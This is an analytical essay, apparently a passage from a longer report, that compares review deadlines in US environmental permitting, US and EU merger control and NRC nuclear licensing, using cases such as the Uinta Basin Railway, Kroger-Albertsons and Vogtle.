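The Uinta Basin Railway is a planned 88-mile line that would connect oil fields in Utah to the national rail network. It needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, which published its notice of intent in June 2019. The Board issued a draft statement in October 2020 and the final one, about 3,600 pages long with its appendices, in August 2021. The process took roughly 26 months, about seven weeks longer than the deadline set in 2023 would have allowed. The Board approved the line in December 2021.

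Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. In August 2023 the D.C. Circuit threw out the approval, partly because the Board had not adequately studied the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. By then the dispute over the approval had lasted 41 months, much longer than the study, which a two-year limit would have shortened by at most a few weeks.

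All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. Brett Kavanaugh, who as an appeals judge had ordered work on Yucca Mountain to resume, wrote the main opinion. It held that the Board did not have to study drilling and refining, which were separate projects outside its control. It also held that courts owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of a statement (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). The Court added that a flaw in a statement need not cancel the approval if there is no reason to think more study would change the agency's decision.

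This ruling probably makes the deadlines easier to meet. Agencies wrote long statements largely because a judge might fault them for any omission, and an agency that expects judges to defer to it can leave more out.

### Does a hurried study end up in court?

The railway's opponents sued even though the study was long and fairly slow, so a careful review can still be challenged in court. Still, there is some evidence that faster reviews increase the legal risk. The R Street Institute reported that agencies which took longer over their documents tended to win more often in court. Agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face lawsuits as others. These are only correlations. The Forest Service decides on logging, which has well-organised opponents who might sue just as often if its reviews took twice as long.

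It is also uncertain how long a lawsuit delays a project, and Joule Post cites two estimates. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that solar and wind projects challenged in court took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the rest. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, reviewed 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

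Suppose an agency saves a year by writing a thinner study, which makes a lawsuit more likely. If a lawsuit adds 3.9 years, the shortcut loses time on average once it raises the chance of a suit by more than about 26 percentage points. If a lawsuit adds 15 months, the threshold is 80 points. The true delay is probably between the two. The 3.9-year figure covers only disputes that reached an appeals court, and a developer can sometimes keep building while a case is pending. The 15-month figure comes from comparing projects that may have differed in other ways, since controversial projects can be slow for reasons other than litigation.

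The Council's official figures also leave out the work of repeat studies, because they exclude supplemental statements. Agencies issued these for 106 actions between 2019 and 2024, for many reasons, including court rulings that the original statement was inadequate.

### Did the review block useful projects?

The complaint that open-ended review holds back good projects is strongest for clean energy. Solar and wind projects have the longest statements, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *NEPA Timelines for Clean Energy Projects*, while hydroelectric and nuclear projects tend to have the shortest. Resources for the Future found that opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed a full statement. Joule Post estimates that a 500-megawatt solar plant costs about $845 million to build, and a developer who has already committed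 that capital earns nothing from it during a 15-month delay.

Slow reviews can harm the environment too. If a wind farm would replace a coal plant, the coal plant keeps running while the agency studies the wind farm. NEPA requires agencies to consider alternatives, including doing nothing, but no one can sue an agency for the pollution its delays cause.

The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the review system, argues that environmental studies are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. The Council's data can't settle this, because a three-year review may include a year in which the developer was looking for money. Reviews could be the main cause of delay for some projects and not for others. Half of all statements are finished within two or three years, which is not obviously long for a dam or a highway that will last fifty years. But a developer can't know in advance whether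 its own review will take a decade. A ceiling clock might help more by limiting the longest reviews than by shortening the typical one.

### Reviews in two weeks

In 2025 the Trump administration also shortened the review when the Council on Environmental Quality replaced its government-wide regulations with nonbinding guidance. Each agency now writes its own procedures. The old regulations required a 30-day wait between the impact statement and the decision, which presumably now applies only where an agency has kept it.

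The Department of the Interior went furthest that April. Citing President Trump's national energy emergency, it said it would finish assessments in about 14 days instead of up to a year, and issue full statements within 28 days, compared with the median of 26 months in 2024. Interior does not seek public comment on the 14-day assessments and can choose whether to seek it on the 28-day statements, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. The procedures cover oil, gas, coal, uranium and critical minerals, but not wind or solar power.

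A survey of breeding birds takes a season, so a reviewer can hardly collect new evidence in 14 days, and Interior must rely on what the applicant has already gathered. The limits therefore work best when the developer has done the study in advance, and the 14 days then cover only the last step. The Department of the Interior (2025) says the procedures speed up its own compliance with three statutes, on environmental review, historic preservation and endangered species. State permit requirements and other federal laws such as the Clean Water Act still apply, and they may delay the project.

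The legal basis is weak because Interior relied on a provision that lets agencies make "alternative arrangements" in an emergency, and the Council was revoking the regulations that contained it at the time. Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* (2025) predicted that opponents would challenge individual approvals as arbitrary, and perhaps the procedures as a whole.

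That July, Congress instead let developers pay for faster reviews. A developer who pays 125% of the cost of the review can get an assessment within 180 days or a full statement within a year. The trade magazine ENR reported in June that the Senate draft would also have protected these reviews from most lawsuits, but Congress dropped that provision. Under the draft, the 180 days start when the developer pays, so the developer controls the start date, which it can't do under the 2023 rules.

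### The 2026 act

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It keeps one-year and two-year deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026), but its largest changes concern lawsuits filed after approval. Opponents have 150 days to sue instead of up to six years. They must have raised the issue during public comment and must allege direct harm. Most importantly, a court that finds a study inadequate can only send it back for correction, and the project may go ahead in the meantime. Judges also can't issue a preliminary injunction solely because of a possible NEPA violation.

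The 150-day limit has drawn the most attention but may matter least. In the memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, which covers the bill as introduced, David Bookbinder (2026), an opponent of the act, concedes that plaintiffs already file as quickly as they can. He objects much more to the new rules on who can sue and what a court may do, which he thinks make the rest of NEPA unenforceable. The environmental law group Earthjustice takes the same view. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, warns that an agency acting in bad faith would have little to fear.

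They are concerned because NEPA never required a good outcome, so the threat of a halted project was the main reason for an agency to study the effects properly. Under the new act, a developer can still ask a judge to hurry a slow agency, but an opponent who proves that a study was poor may not get a better one until after the mine has opened. The act also changes the earlier trade-off between haste and litigation, because a developer now risks much less delay from a thin study.

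Supporters can reply that agencies won 71% of challenges, so many projects waited years for a judge to confirm the original decision. Clean energy companies, oil and gas producers, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, backed the bill, according to Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026). Multiple tribal groups and many environmental advocates opposed it. The bill as introduced would also have let a developer ask for a full statement where a shorter assessment would be enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). A developer might want a full statement if it or its lenders expected a lawsuit.

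Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and they need enough staff to carry them out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must authorise and then appropriate money to rebuild the agencies if it wants them to do permitting well. Without money like the drug companies' fees, an environmental office facing a deadline has to choose between a thinner study and a late one, and under the new act the thinner study is less likely than the late one to stop the project.

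## Merger review: silence lets the deal close

Two companies that want to merge in the United States may complete the deal once a waiting period ends, even if the government has said nothing about it. An official who objects has to persuade a court to stop them. By contrast, a developer whose environmental review runs late can ask a judge to hurry the agency, but can't build in the meantime.

Before 1976, companies did not have to tell the government about a merger in advance, so officials sometimes could not examine one until it had taken effect. Enforcers pressed Congress for earlier notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), and supporters compared separating merged companies to "trying to unscramble an omelet". In 1957, the government sued over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of a potential rival. The Supreme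 Court ordered El Paso to give the company up in 1964, but the two did not separate until 1974.

Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act). Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then wait before closing. The rule covers roughly 15–20% of American deals.

### Thirty days, then thirty more

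Suppose two makers of hospital beds both file complete notifications on 1 March. The two agencies decide which of them will review the deal, and the companies may not close until 31 March. Before then, the agency can end the wait, send each company a "second request" (a long demand for documents and data), or let the wait run out.

Most deals never receive a second request. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025, according to the FTC's *FY 2025 HSR Annual Report*. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments* (2026) lists 20 second requests from the FTC and 21 from the Justice Department, about 2% of the total.

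A second request usually keeps the companies from closing until 30 days after both have "substantially complied." In an example in the timing rule, 16 CFR 803.10, the agency sends its requests on day 26, the companies answer on days 35 and 44, and the wait ends on day 74. In practice, companies usually take months to answer, and the work can cost millions of dollars in legal fees.

When the second period ends, the companies can close unless a court has ordered them not to. Under the U.S. Code, only a federal judge can lengthen that period without the companies' consent. The agency can't stop the clock just because its staff are busy. It can dispute whether the companies have complied with its demand for information, and if a judge agrees that they haven't, the wait continues until they do. A company that thinks the demand is excessive can appeal to a senior official who is not working on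 the case.

The companies can't close the deal until the waiting period ends, and the agency has until then to act. If it doesn't, the deal can go ahead, and some proposals for AI laws would copy this default. Unlike an FDA reviewer, a merger reviewer who still has doubts can't simply let the date pass.

There are two reasons to let a merger close when the government doesn't act. Most mergers are harmless, and 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation, a figure that a federal court relied on in February 2026. The law also lets the government sue later, even if it did nothing during the waiting period. The value of a later lawsuit depends on whether anyone can undo a merger after the companies have combined.

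### The European version

The European Commission reviews mergers between companies with large sales in the European Union. The EU Merger Regulation of 2004 sets the deadlines in working days. The first phase lasts 25 days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission still has serious doubts, it opens an in-depth review of 90 days. Concessions offered on or after the 55th day add 15 days, and the review can be extended by up to 20 more with the companies' agreement, for a maximum of 125.

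If the Commission reaches no decision by the deadline, the law treats the merger as cleared. This is called deemed clearance, and the Commission almost never lets it happen. One reason may be that it can block a merger more easily than its American counterparts can, because it can prohibit the deal by its own decision and leave the companies to appeal.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
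| First period | 30 days | 25 working days, or 35 |
| Second period | Usually 30 days, once both companies have answered the second request | 90 working days, up to 125 |
| If information is missing | The second period doesn't start | The Commission can stop the clock |
| To block a merger | The agency needs a court order | The Commission issues a prohibition |
| If time runs out | The companies may close | The law treats the merger as cleared |

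The European Commission's power to stop the clock considerably weakens the time limits on its merger reviews. If a company doesn't answer a request for information in time, the Commission can demand the answer in a formal decision, and the time limit is suspended until it receives a complete one. The South Korean shipbuilder Hyundai Heavy Industries notified its purchase of Daewoo Shipbuilding on 12 November 2019. The Commission opened an in-depth review that December, suspended it three times, partly during the pandemic, and prohibited the deal on 13 January 2022. The whole process took 26 months, although the time limits add up to about seven.

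The American agencies don't need this power as much, because slow answers already delay the start of their second 30 days. Under either system, a company that submits its documents late mostly delays its own deal.

### Two deals by the calendar

The supermarket chain Kroger announced its $24.6 billion purchase of its rival Albertsons on 14 October 2022. The FTC sent second requests in early December and sued to block the deal on 26 February 2024, 500 days after the announcement. A federal judge in Oregon blocked the merger on 10 December 2024, and Albertsons called it off the next day. The FTC's two statutory periods account for about 60 of the 500 days, and the companies needed much of the rest to prepare their filings, answer the requests and negotiate.

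In Europe, most of the uncounted time comes before the review clock starts. Microsoft announced its $69 billion purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard on 18 January 2022 but did not formally notify the European Commission until 30 September, 255 days later. The first phase ended on 8 November, when the Commission opened an in-depth review with a deadline of 23 March 2023, later extended to 22 May. The Commission cleared the deal on 15 May, on condition that Microsoft license its games to rival cloud-streaming services for ten years. The formal review took 227 days, four weeks less than the period before notification.

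The American review of the same deal shows how much the default matters. The FTC challenged the purchase in December 2022 before its in-house judge, but companies can close a deal while such a case is pending. When Microsoft seemed ready to close in June 2023, the FTC asked a federal court to stop it. The judge refused in July, a week before the merger agreement was due to expire. Within days the companies were free to close under American law, but they waited until October because they still had to satisfy the British regulator.

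Kroger's deal took longer than most to reach a lawsuit. By the law firm Dechert's running tally, significant American investigations in the first half of the 2020s averaged roughly a year from the announcement, and in-depth European ones about a year and a half. The American average has probably fallen since. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that second-request investigations have become shorter under the Trump administration.

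All such averages are uncertain because the agencies publicise relatively few of the investigations they close. According to Akin's *Agency Time Report Vol. 5* (2026), the two agencies issued 59 second requests in fiscal 2024 but reported only 17 enforcement actions that calendar year. To fill the gap, Akin also counts deals that the companies announced had closed but on which the government made no statement. Mergers that companies quietly abandon, perhaps after a long investigation, are harder to find.

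### Buying more time

Companies often want the agency to have more than 30 days, because the alternative is a second request. They can withdraw the notification just before the first period ends and file it again. If the bed makers withdrew on 30 March and refiled on 1 April, they would have to wait until 1 May, giving the agency about 60 days in total to satisfy itself that the deal was harmless. According to the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*, a buyer can refile without a second fee only once, during the first waiting period, before a second request arrives and within two business days of withdrawing.

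Companies and officials can also start talking before the deal is filed. In the United States these talks are voluntary, and companies with difficult deals use them to give officials more time and narrow any second request, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). In Brussels they are routine and often last months. The Commission can reject a notification as incomplete, so a company that files before officials are satisfied may not start the clock. Official figures on merger reviews leave out this delay, just as figures on environmental statements leave out work done before the notice of intent.

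After a second request, the companies usually sign a timing agreement, in which they agree to wait longer than the law requires before closing. Under the FTC's model agreement, they promise not to close for 60 to 90 days after complying with the request, and staff may ask for longer in complicated industries. They must give 30 days' notice before certifying that they have complied, and another 30 before closing. If the FTC seeks a preliminary injunction, they agree not to close until the fifth business day after the court rules. The 2019 text of the model also extends every date, day for day, if a lapse in funding from Congress closes the agency, a provision the HSR Act lacks.

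Timing agreements don't change the statutory waiting period, which still expires 30 days after the companies comply. Companies sign them because rushing the agency is risky. The FTC warns that companies that limit its time may lose their chance to meet the bureau's leaders or the commissioners, because the agency will be busy preparing a case. A company that refuses to wait may force the agency to choose between suing and giving up, and staff who have already spent months on the deal may well prefer to sue.

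In July 2026 the Justice Department offered companies a faster review in return for such a promise. It will name the documents most likely to settle its concerns and review those first. According to WilmerHale's *A Faster Track to Merger Clearance* (2026), it offers a meeting with the Antitrust Division's leaders within 21 days of receiving those documents, then decides whether to close the investigation, narrow the request or insist on full compliance. Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* (2026) notes that the usual wait after full compliance falls from 90 days in the Division's 2022 model to 60. The companies still give up rights, and Davis Polk's *DOJ revives "expedited" merger review process* (2026) advises them to consider the timing concessions carefully.

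The 60-day wait is still twice as long as the one in the statute. So the ceiling clock works much as Congress wrote it for the 98% of deals that don't receive a second request, but for the rest it mostly sets the terms of a negotiation.

### Deadlines the companies set themselves

Merger agreements have deadlines too. Most contain a date after which either side may walk away, and lenders may charge a "ticking fee" that grows with each month of delay. An investigation can therefore end a deal without any ruling on whether it is lawful. The FTC is unsympathetic to companies that ask it to hurry a settlement because of a date they chose themselves, citing an agreement that allowed only four months to close.

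If the second waiting period began only after both companies had answered the second request, the target of a hostile cash offer to shareholders could delay the bid indefinitely by never answering. Congress prevented this by starting the period, which is 10 days for these offers, once the buyer has complied, even if the target hasn't.

The American rules haven't solved the problem of late concessions. Kroger offered in September 2023 to sell 413 stores to a grocery wholesaler, and in April 2024, two months after the FTC sued, it raised the number to 579. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the two agencies complain that companies sometimes propose such changes very late in a review or during the lawsuit. By then the staff have collected evidence on the original deal, and they can't extend the waiting period to study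 the new one. A judge may then have to rule on a version of the merger that no agency has reviewed.

The agencies are considering whether to require a new or supplementary filing in these cases. That would remove the advantage of offering a remedy late, but it might discourage companies from offering one that works. Under Europe's simpler rule, companies must normally propose remedies within 65 working days of the start of the in-depth review, and a proposal late in that period automatically lengthens the review.

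Companies can also structure a deal to avoid filing. The FTC and the Justice Department report a rise in transactions that effectively eliminate a competitor without a formal purchase. In a "reverse acquihire", one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology, leaving a firm that still exists but can no longer compete. No waiting period applies, so officials who object later may have to challenge the deal after it closes, as they often did before 1976.

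### The surge of 2021

Reported mergers more than doubled, from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal 2021, but the number of staff and the number of days they had for review did not. The Justice Department and the FTC suspended early termination in February 2021, so even the simplest deals had to wait the full 30 days. This saved staff the time they would have spent on early releases but gave them no extra days to study a suspicious deal.

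That August the FTC began sending form letters about deals it could not fully investigate in time. The letters told companies that the investigation remained open, that the agency might later find the merger unlawful, and that companies that closed their deals did so "at their own risk". Receiving a letter did not mean the FTC had found anything wrong, as WilmerHale's *The FTC's New "Warning Letter" in Merger Reviews* (2021) pointed out.

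The letters had no legal force. Once the waiting period had expired, a company could legally close its deal with or without a letter, as Mondaq's *One Bite at the Apple or Two* explains. The government could already sue over a closed merger, so the letters only reminded companies of an existing risk. They might still have deterred a cautious buyer, or led buyers and sellers to bargain over who should bear that risk, but the agency could not block a deal just because it had run out of time.

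Second requests rose too, but only from 48 to 65, so their share of reported deals fell from about 3% to less than 2%. At the earlier rate there would have been roughly 100. Some of the gap may reflect a boom in financial deals that posed little threat to competition, and some may be mergers that should have been examined more closely. The figures don't show how much of the gap each explains, and there is little evidence of what investigators would have found in the mergers they didn't investigate.

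### Why a closed merger is hard to undo

Soon after closing, the merged company starts to combine the two businesses by closing duplicate factories, moving customers to one computer system and dismissing one of the two sales forces. A court can order it to sell what it bought, but the business it sells may no longer have the managers, customers or products that made it a competitor. Meanwhile, buyers may pay higher prices for years. Kenneth Elzinga's 1969 study *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* found that most of the court-ordered remedies it examined had failed to restore competition. The Georgetown course Applied Antitrust (2026) cites the study on the origins of the HSR Act.

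The market also changes before a court rules on a closed deal. The FTC investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it close. It sued in December 2020 to undo the purchase and lost in November 2025 after a trial. The judge held that the FTC had to prove that Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had a monopoly at the time of the ruling and not merely in the past. By 2025 the market included TikTok, which did not exist in 2012.

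Cases like this are rare, so the chance of a later lawsuit is a weak substitute for stopping a harmful merger in time, and the agencies have good reason to treat the end of the waiting period as nearly final. State enforcers can also bring their own cases. They sued over Paramount Skydance's planned $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and have since settled, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*.

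### A bigger form or a longer wait

An agency with a fixed 30 days to review a deal can try to get more done by asking for more information on the first day. In 2023 the FTC proposed a much larger notification form, which it estimated would take an average of 144 hours to prepare, up from 37. The version it unanimously adopted in October 2024 cut the estimate to 68 hours. Companies had to describe their reasons for the deal, the products they both sold or were developing, and their recent acquisitions. The form took effect on 10 February 2025, and in return the agencies resumed early termination of waiting periods.

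Business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the new form. The judge read the HSR Act as requiring the FTC to show that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs, which the government had estimated at about $139 million a year. The FTC had not named any illegal merger from the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The court also found that the FTC had not shown the form would save staff time, since every company would bear the cost and at most 8% of deals would benefit.

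That is a fair objection to a form that goes to everyone. The demand for a named example is hard to meet, though, because an agency that lacked the information to spot a harmful deal may never have learned that it missed one. The FTC could perhaps have answered with studies of mergers that closed without a second request and then raised prices.

The appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal, so companies went back to the old one in March 2026, though they may still use the new, longer form. In May the court paused the case until 31 December 2026 while the agencies consider revisions, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation Leaving Current Form In Place* (2026). The agencies aimed to publish a new proposal by the end of the year.

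Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the form, also wanted Congress to lengthen the first waiting period, arguing that it was set when filings were fewer and simpler. A 2022 bill would have raised it from 30 days to 120. Staff would have had more time to find suspect deals, but the 92% of deals that need no investigation would also have waited longer unless the agencies released them early, which they declined to do from 2021 to 2025.

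## Nuclear reactors: no operation until every criterion is met

Under Part 52 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules, the owner of a new reactor may not start it until the NRC finds that it meets every acceptance criterion in its licence. The NRC has no deadline for that finding, so the owner gains nothing by waiting, whereas merging companies may close their deal if the government does nothing for long enough. The Part 52 requirement is the clearest condition-based gate in US law, and only two reactors have passed it so far.

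### Why the NRC writes the criteria first

Until 1989, a utility needed two separate approvals from the NRC: a construction permit, issued on the basis of a preliminary design, and an operating licence, considered when the plant was nearly finished. Opponents could contest the second approval after the utility had spent its money. At Shoreham, on Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on a reactor and was then held up by a dispute over how to evacuate the area. By the time the NRC granted the full licence in 1989, the utility had agreed with New York State to close the plant, which never ran commercially.

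Part 52, which the NRC adopted that year, lets a company apply for a single combined licence to build and operate a plant. The NRC and the public can debate the design before construction starts. Because nobody can inspect the plant before it is built, the licence also lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out during construction, with acceptance criteria for each.

Suppose a design relies on a tank of emergency cooling water above the reactor. The licence states that the tank will hold enough water, requires the company to measure the finished tank, and gives the minimum volume in gallons. The company measures the tank, keeps the record and notifies the NRC that it has met the criterion. NRC staff review the notice and may also have inspected the work.

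The last stage does have some deadlines, which appear in eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*, the government's online text of the rule. The company must announce its planned fuel-loading date at least 270 days ahead. The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days ahead, and opponents then have 60 days to request a hearing, with initial evidence that the plant fails a particular criterion and that the failure would endanger the public. If the NRC grants a hearing, it can let the reactor run in the meantime if it is satisfied that the public is protected. It should rule on the objections by the fuel-loading date or 180 days after the notice, whichever is later, but only "to the maximum possible extent". The reactor stays off until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria, even if that finding is late.

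### Vogtle, from application to finding

Southern Nuclear, part of the utility group Southern Company, wanted to add two reactors to its Vogtle plant near Waynesboro, Georgia. It chose the AP1000, a water-cooled design by Westinghouse.

| Date | Unit 3 at Vogtle |
|---|---|
| August 2006 | Southern applies for early approval of the site |
| March 2008 | Southern applies for a combined licence |
| August 2011 | NRC staff complete their safety evaluation |
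| February 2012 | The Commission approves the licence |
| 29 July 2022 | Southern finishes documenting all 398 criteria |
| 3 August 2022 | The NRC finds that the plant meets them |
| July 2023 | Commercial operation begins |

The review before the licence took 46 months, largely because the design was still changing. The NRC had certified the AP1000 in 2006, but Westinghouse applied to amend the design in May 2007, ten months before Southern filed. In October 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse that the company had not shown that the redesigned shield building, which surrounds the reactor's containment, was strong enough. The NRC approved the amended design in December 2011 and granted the Vogtle licence about six weeks later by a vote of four to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment to apply the safety lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

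Construction then took more than ten years. In 2009 the company expected unit 3 to start in 2016 and unit 4 in 2017, and put the investment at $14 billion, according to Power Magazine. It kept those dates when it received the licence in 2012, so the later seven-year delay can't be blamed on the review. Factories delivered large prefabricated sections late, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. By January 2022 the estimated cost had reached $32 billion to $34 billion, according to Industrial Info Resources.

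Regulation did cause some of the delay during construction. The steel reinforcement for the unit 3 foundation did not match the certified design, and the company had to obtain a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete in March 2013. This delayed the project by months rather than years.

The final review took five days. Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022) gives 29 July as the date the documents were complete, and the NRC made its finding on 3 August. The NRC could finish this quickly because its staff had checked the notices as they arrived over the years, and the Commission had delegated the finding to them. Unit 4 received its finding in July 2023 and began commercial operation the following April.

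Two AP1000 reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina had nearly the same licence and faced the same gate. Their owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, long before the NRC had to decide whether the reactors could start.

### Why this gate is easier to write than most

Most of the Vogtle criteria were things an engineer could measure, such as pressure, flow rate or wall thickness. They protect the applicant as well as the public, because a company can read them years before it has to meet them, and an official who becomes nervous near the end can't simply ask for more proof. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points out that the Commission has no authority to withhold a licence from a reactor that meets the stated requirements.

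The criteria can be written before construction only because engineers have run water-cooled reactors since the 1950s. They know how the fuel behaves, how pipes fail and which pumps matter in an emergency, so a cooling-water tank of the right size is good evidence that the reactor will stay cool. The design also has to stay nearly the same during the decade of construction, or the criteria will no longer match the plant.

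Developers of newer reactors seem to find it harder to fix their criteria in advance. The three advanced reactor projects that received construction permits in 2026 all used the older two-step route, which lets a company start building on a preliminary design and make the full safety case later. The developers presumably accepted a second licensing decision because they could not yet commit to every detail. If nuclear engineers with a new design prefer not to fix their criteria in advance, regulators of a less familiar technology will probably struggle to do so.

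### What 398 met criteria leave uncertain

A company that can't meet a criterion, or no longer wants to, can ask the NRC to change it. Many such requests are sensible, since builders learn things that designers didn't know. The licence originally contained more than 398 criteria, but the NRC let Southern merge overlapping ones during construction. The NRC bases its final finding on the amended list, however, so the finding's value depends on how carefully the NRC judged each amendment. The NRC has since proposed rules meant to reduce the need for amendments and exemptions, citing lessons from licensing new reactors.

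The finding also relies heavily on the company's own records. In its official notice, the NRC (2022) said it based the finding mainly on its staff's review of Southern's notifications and their inspections of related work. Staff can't watch every weld and measurement, so they inspect a selection and rely on the company's quality system for the rest.

Two episodes at unit 3 show the weakness and the strength of this arrangement. In 2021 an NRC team found that workers had installed some safety cables too close together, so that one fault might have disabled a system and its backup. Good paperwork can conceal this kind of defect, and people had to look at the cables to find out how far it went. In early 2022 Southern announced another delay of three to six months, partly because many inspection records were incomplete. Southern could have started the reactor with those records missing if approval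 had been automatic after a fixed time, but the gate required it to finish them, at considerable cost, whether or not the equipment was sound.

### Did open-ended review stifle the industry?

*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump's executive order of May 2025, blames the NRC for the fall in new reactors. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Of those the NRC has authorised since 1978, only two have entered commercial operation, both at Vogtle. The order says the NRC has tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" and charges applicants by the hour, so longer reviews bring in more fees.

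The NRC gains little by billing an applicant for more hours. Congress sets its budget and requires it to recover nearly all of that money from the industry, so extra fees from one applicant mostly reduce what other companies pay. But applying is expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application for its first design. Few start-ups can raise that much before they have a product to sell.

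But some reactors were never completed even after the NRC approved them. From 2012 to 2018 it licensed 14 at eight sites. Companies started building four and finished two, while cheap natural gas made the others unattractive. The decline after 1978 also had earlier causes. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, including those ordered before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, former NRC chairs Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025) note that the agency has licensed about 50 reactors to operate since the accident. That is consistent with the order's figure, because most of those plants had received their construction permits before 1978.

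Financing and construction therefore seem to explain more of the shortage than the length of reviews. But regulation affects both, because nuclear-grade parts need extensive documentation and a builder waiting for an amendment keeps paying workers and interest. We also can't tell from the record how many companies never applied because they expected a long review.

### The spent-fuel halt of 2012 to 2014

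The NRC's licences relied on a general finding that plants could safely store used fuel until a permanent repository opened. This finding became hard to defend after the planned repository at Yucca Mountain stalled, and in June 2012 the D.C. Circuit threw it out in *New York v. NRC*. The judges held that the agency had to consider what would happen if no repository ever opened, and to examine the risks of leaks and fires in storage pools more closely.

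That August the Commission announced that it would issue no licence that depended on the finding until it had dealt with the ruling. Staff continued their reviews, but final decisions on new reactors and licence renewals stopped for two years, until the Commission adopted a new environmental study and rule in August 2014. Companies had to wait however good their applications were, and they could do nothing to meet the missing condition.

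The halt did less damage than it might have because Vogtle and V.C. Summer already had their licences, and operating reactors could keep running if their owners had applied for renewal in good time. Indian Point 2 in New York kept running this way after its original licence expired in 2013. A ceiling clock would hardly have helped the companies that had to wait. It would have forced the NRC either to issue licences based on a finding a court had just rejected, or to refuse applicants who had done nothing wrong.

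### Eighteen months

Congress had already told the NRC to publish target schedules for its reviews, but they weren't binding. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 entitles applicants that use an already licensed design at a site with a present or former reactor to a final decision within 25 months of the NRC accepting the application. The May 2025 order set a limit of 18 months for new reactors "of any type", and a year for decisions on keeping an existing reactor running.

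The order directs the NRC to write these limits into its regulations and to allow pauses only when the applicant is at fault. A cap on hourly fees is supposed to make the NRC bear the cost of overruns. This penalty is similar to the FDA's in that it affects the agency's money and not the product's legal status. The order does not automatically approve late applications, so the NRC can still refuse one when it is short of time. The order's last section also states that it gives no one a right to sue.

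The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had adopted 18-month schedules for construction permits and for licences by the end of June 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC’s David Wright visits the Hill and more NRC news*. The NRC issued three construction permits in 2026.

| Plant | Type | Application to permit | Reported review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | Sodium-cooled | About 2 years | 18 months |
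| Clinch River, Tennessee | Water-cooled | About 16 months | 14 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | Gas-cooled | About 19 months | 18 months |

The two columns differ because the official count starts when the NRC accepts an application, not when the company files it. For Kemmerer, the count also seems to stop before the permit was issued. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* reports that the NRC finished the review in 18 months, but the formal review began in May 2024 and the permit came in March 2026, 22 months later. The NRC first planned to finish by August 2026, then moved its target up to the end of 2025 and missed it by three months. ANS's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* also mentions years of work with the NRC before the company filed, which no column includes.

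The Clinch River review was the fastest, finishing four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The project had advantages unrelated to the deadline, since its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, already held an early permit for the site, and the reactor is cooled by water like the rest of the American fleet. Burns and colleagues add that the NRC was already issuing construction permits for advanced reactors ahead of schedule before the White House intervened. The order probably sped up the reviews, but some of the improvement began before it.

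### Fitting the review into the time

Much of the NRC's rule-writing in late 2026 reduces or rearranges the work done within the 18 months. A rule completed in October lets a company rely on tests and analyses from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorised. Another changes public hearings, which used to wait for the staff's technical review and often took years. Hearings will now start as soon as the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, and most should finish in about a year, according to the NRC announcement carried by Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). This saves time without removing any step, though opponents may have to argue their case before the staff finishes its evaluation.

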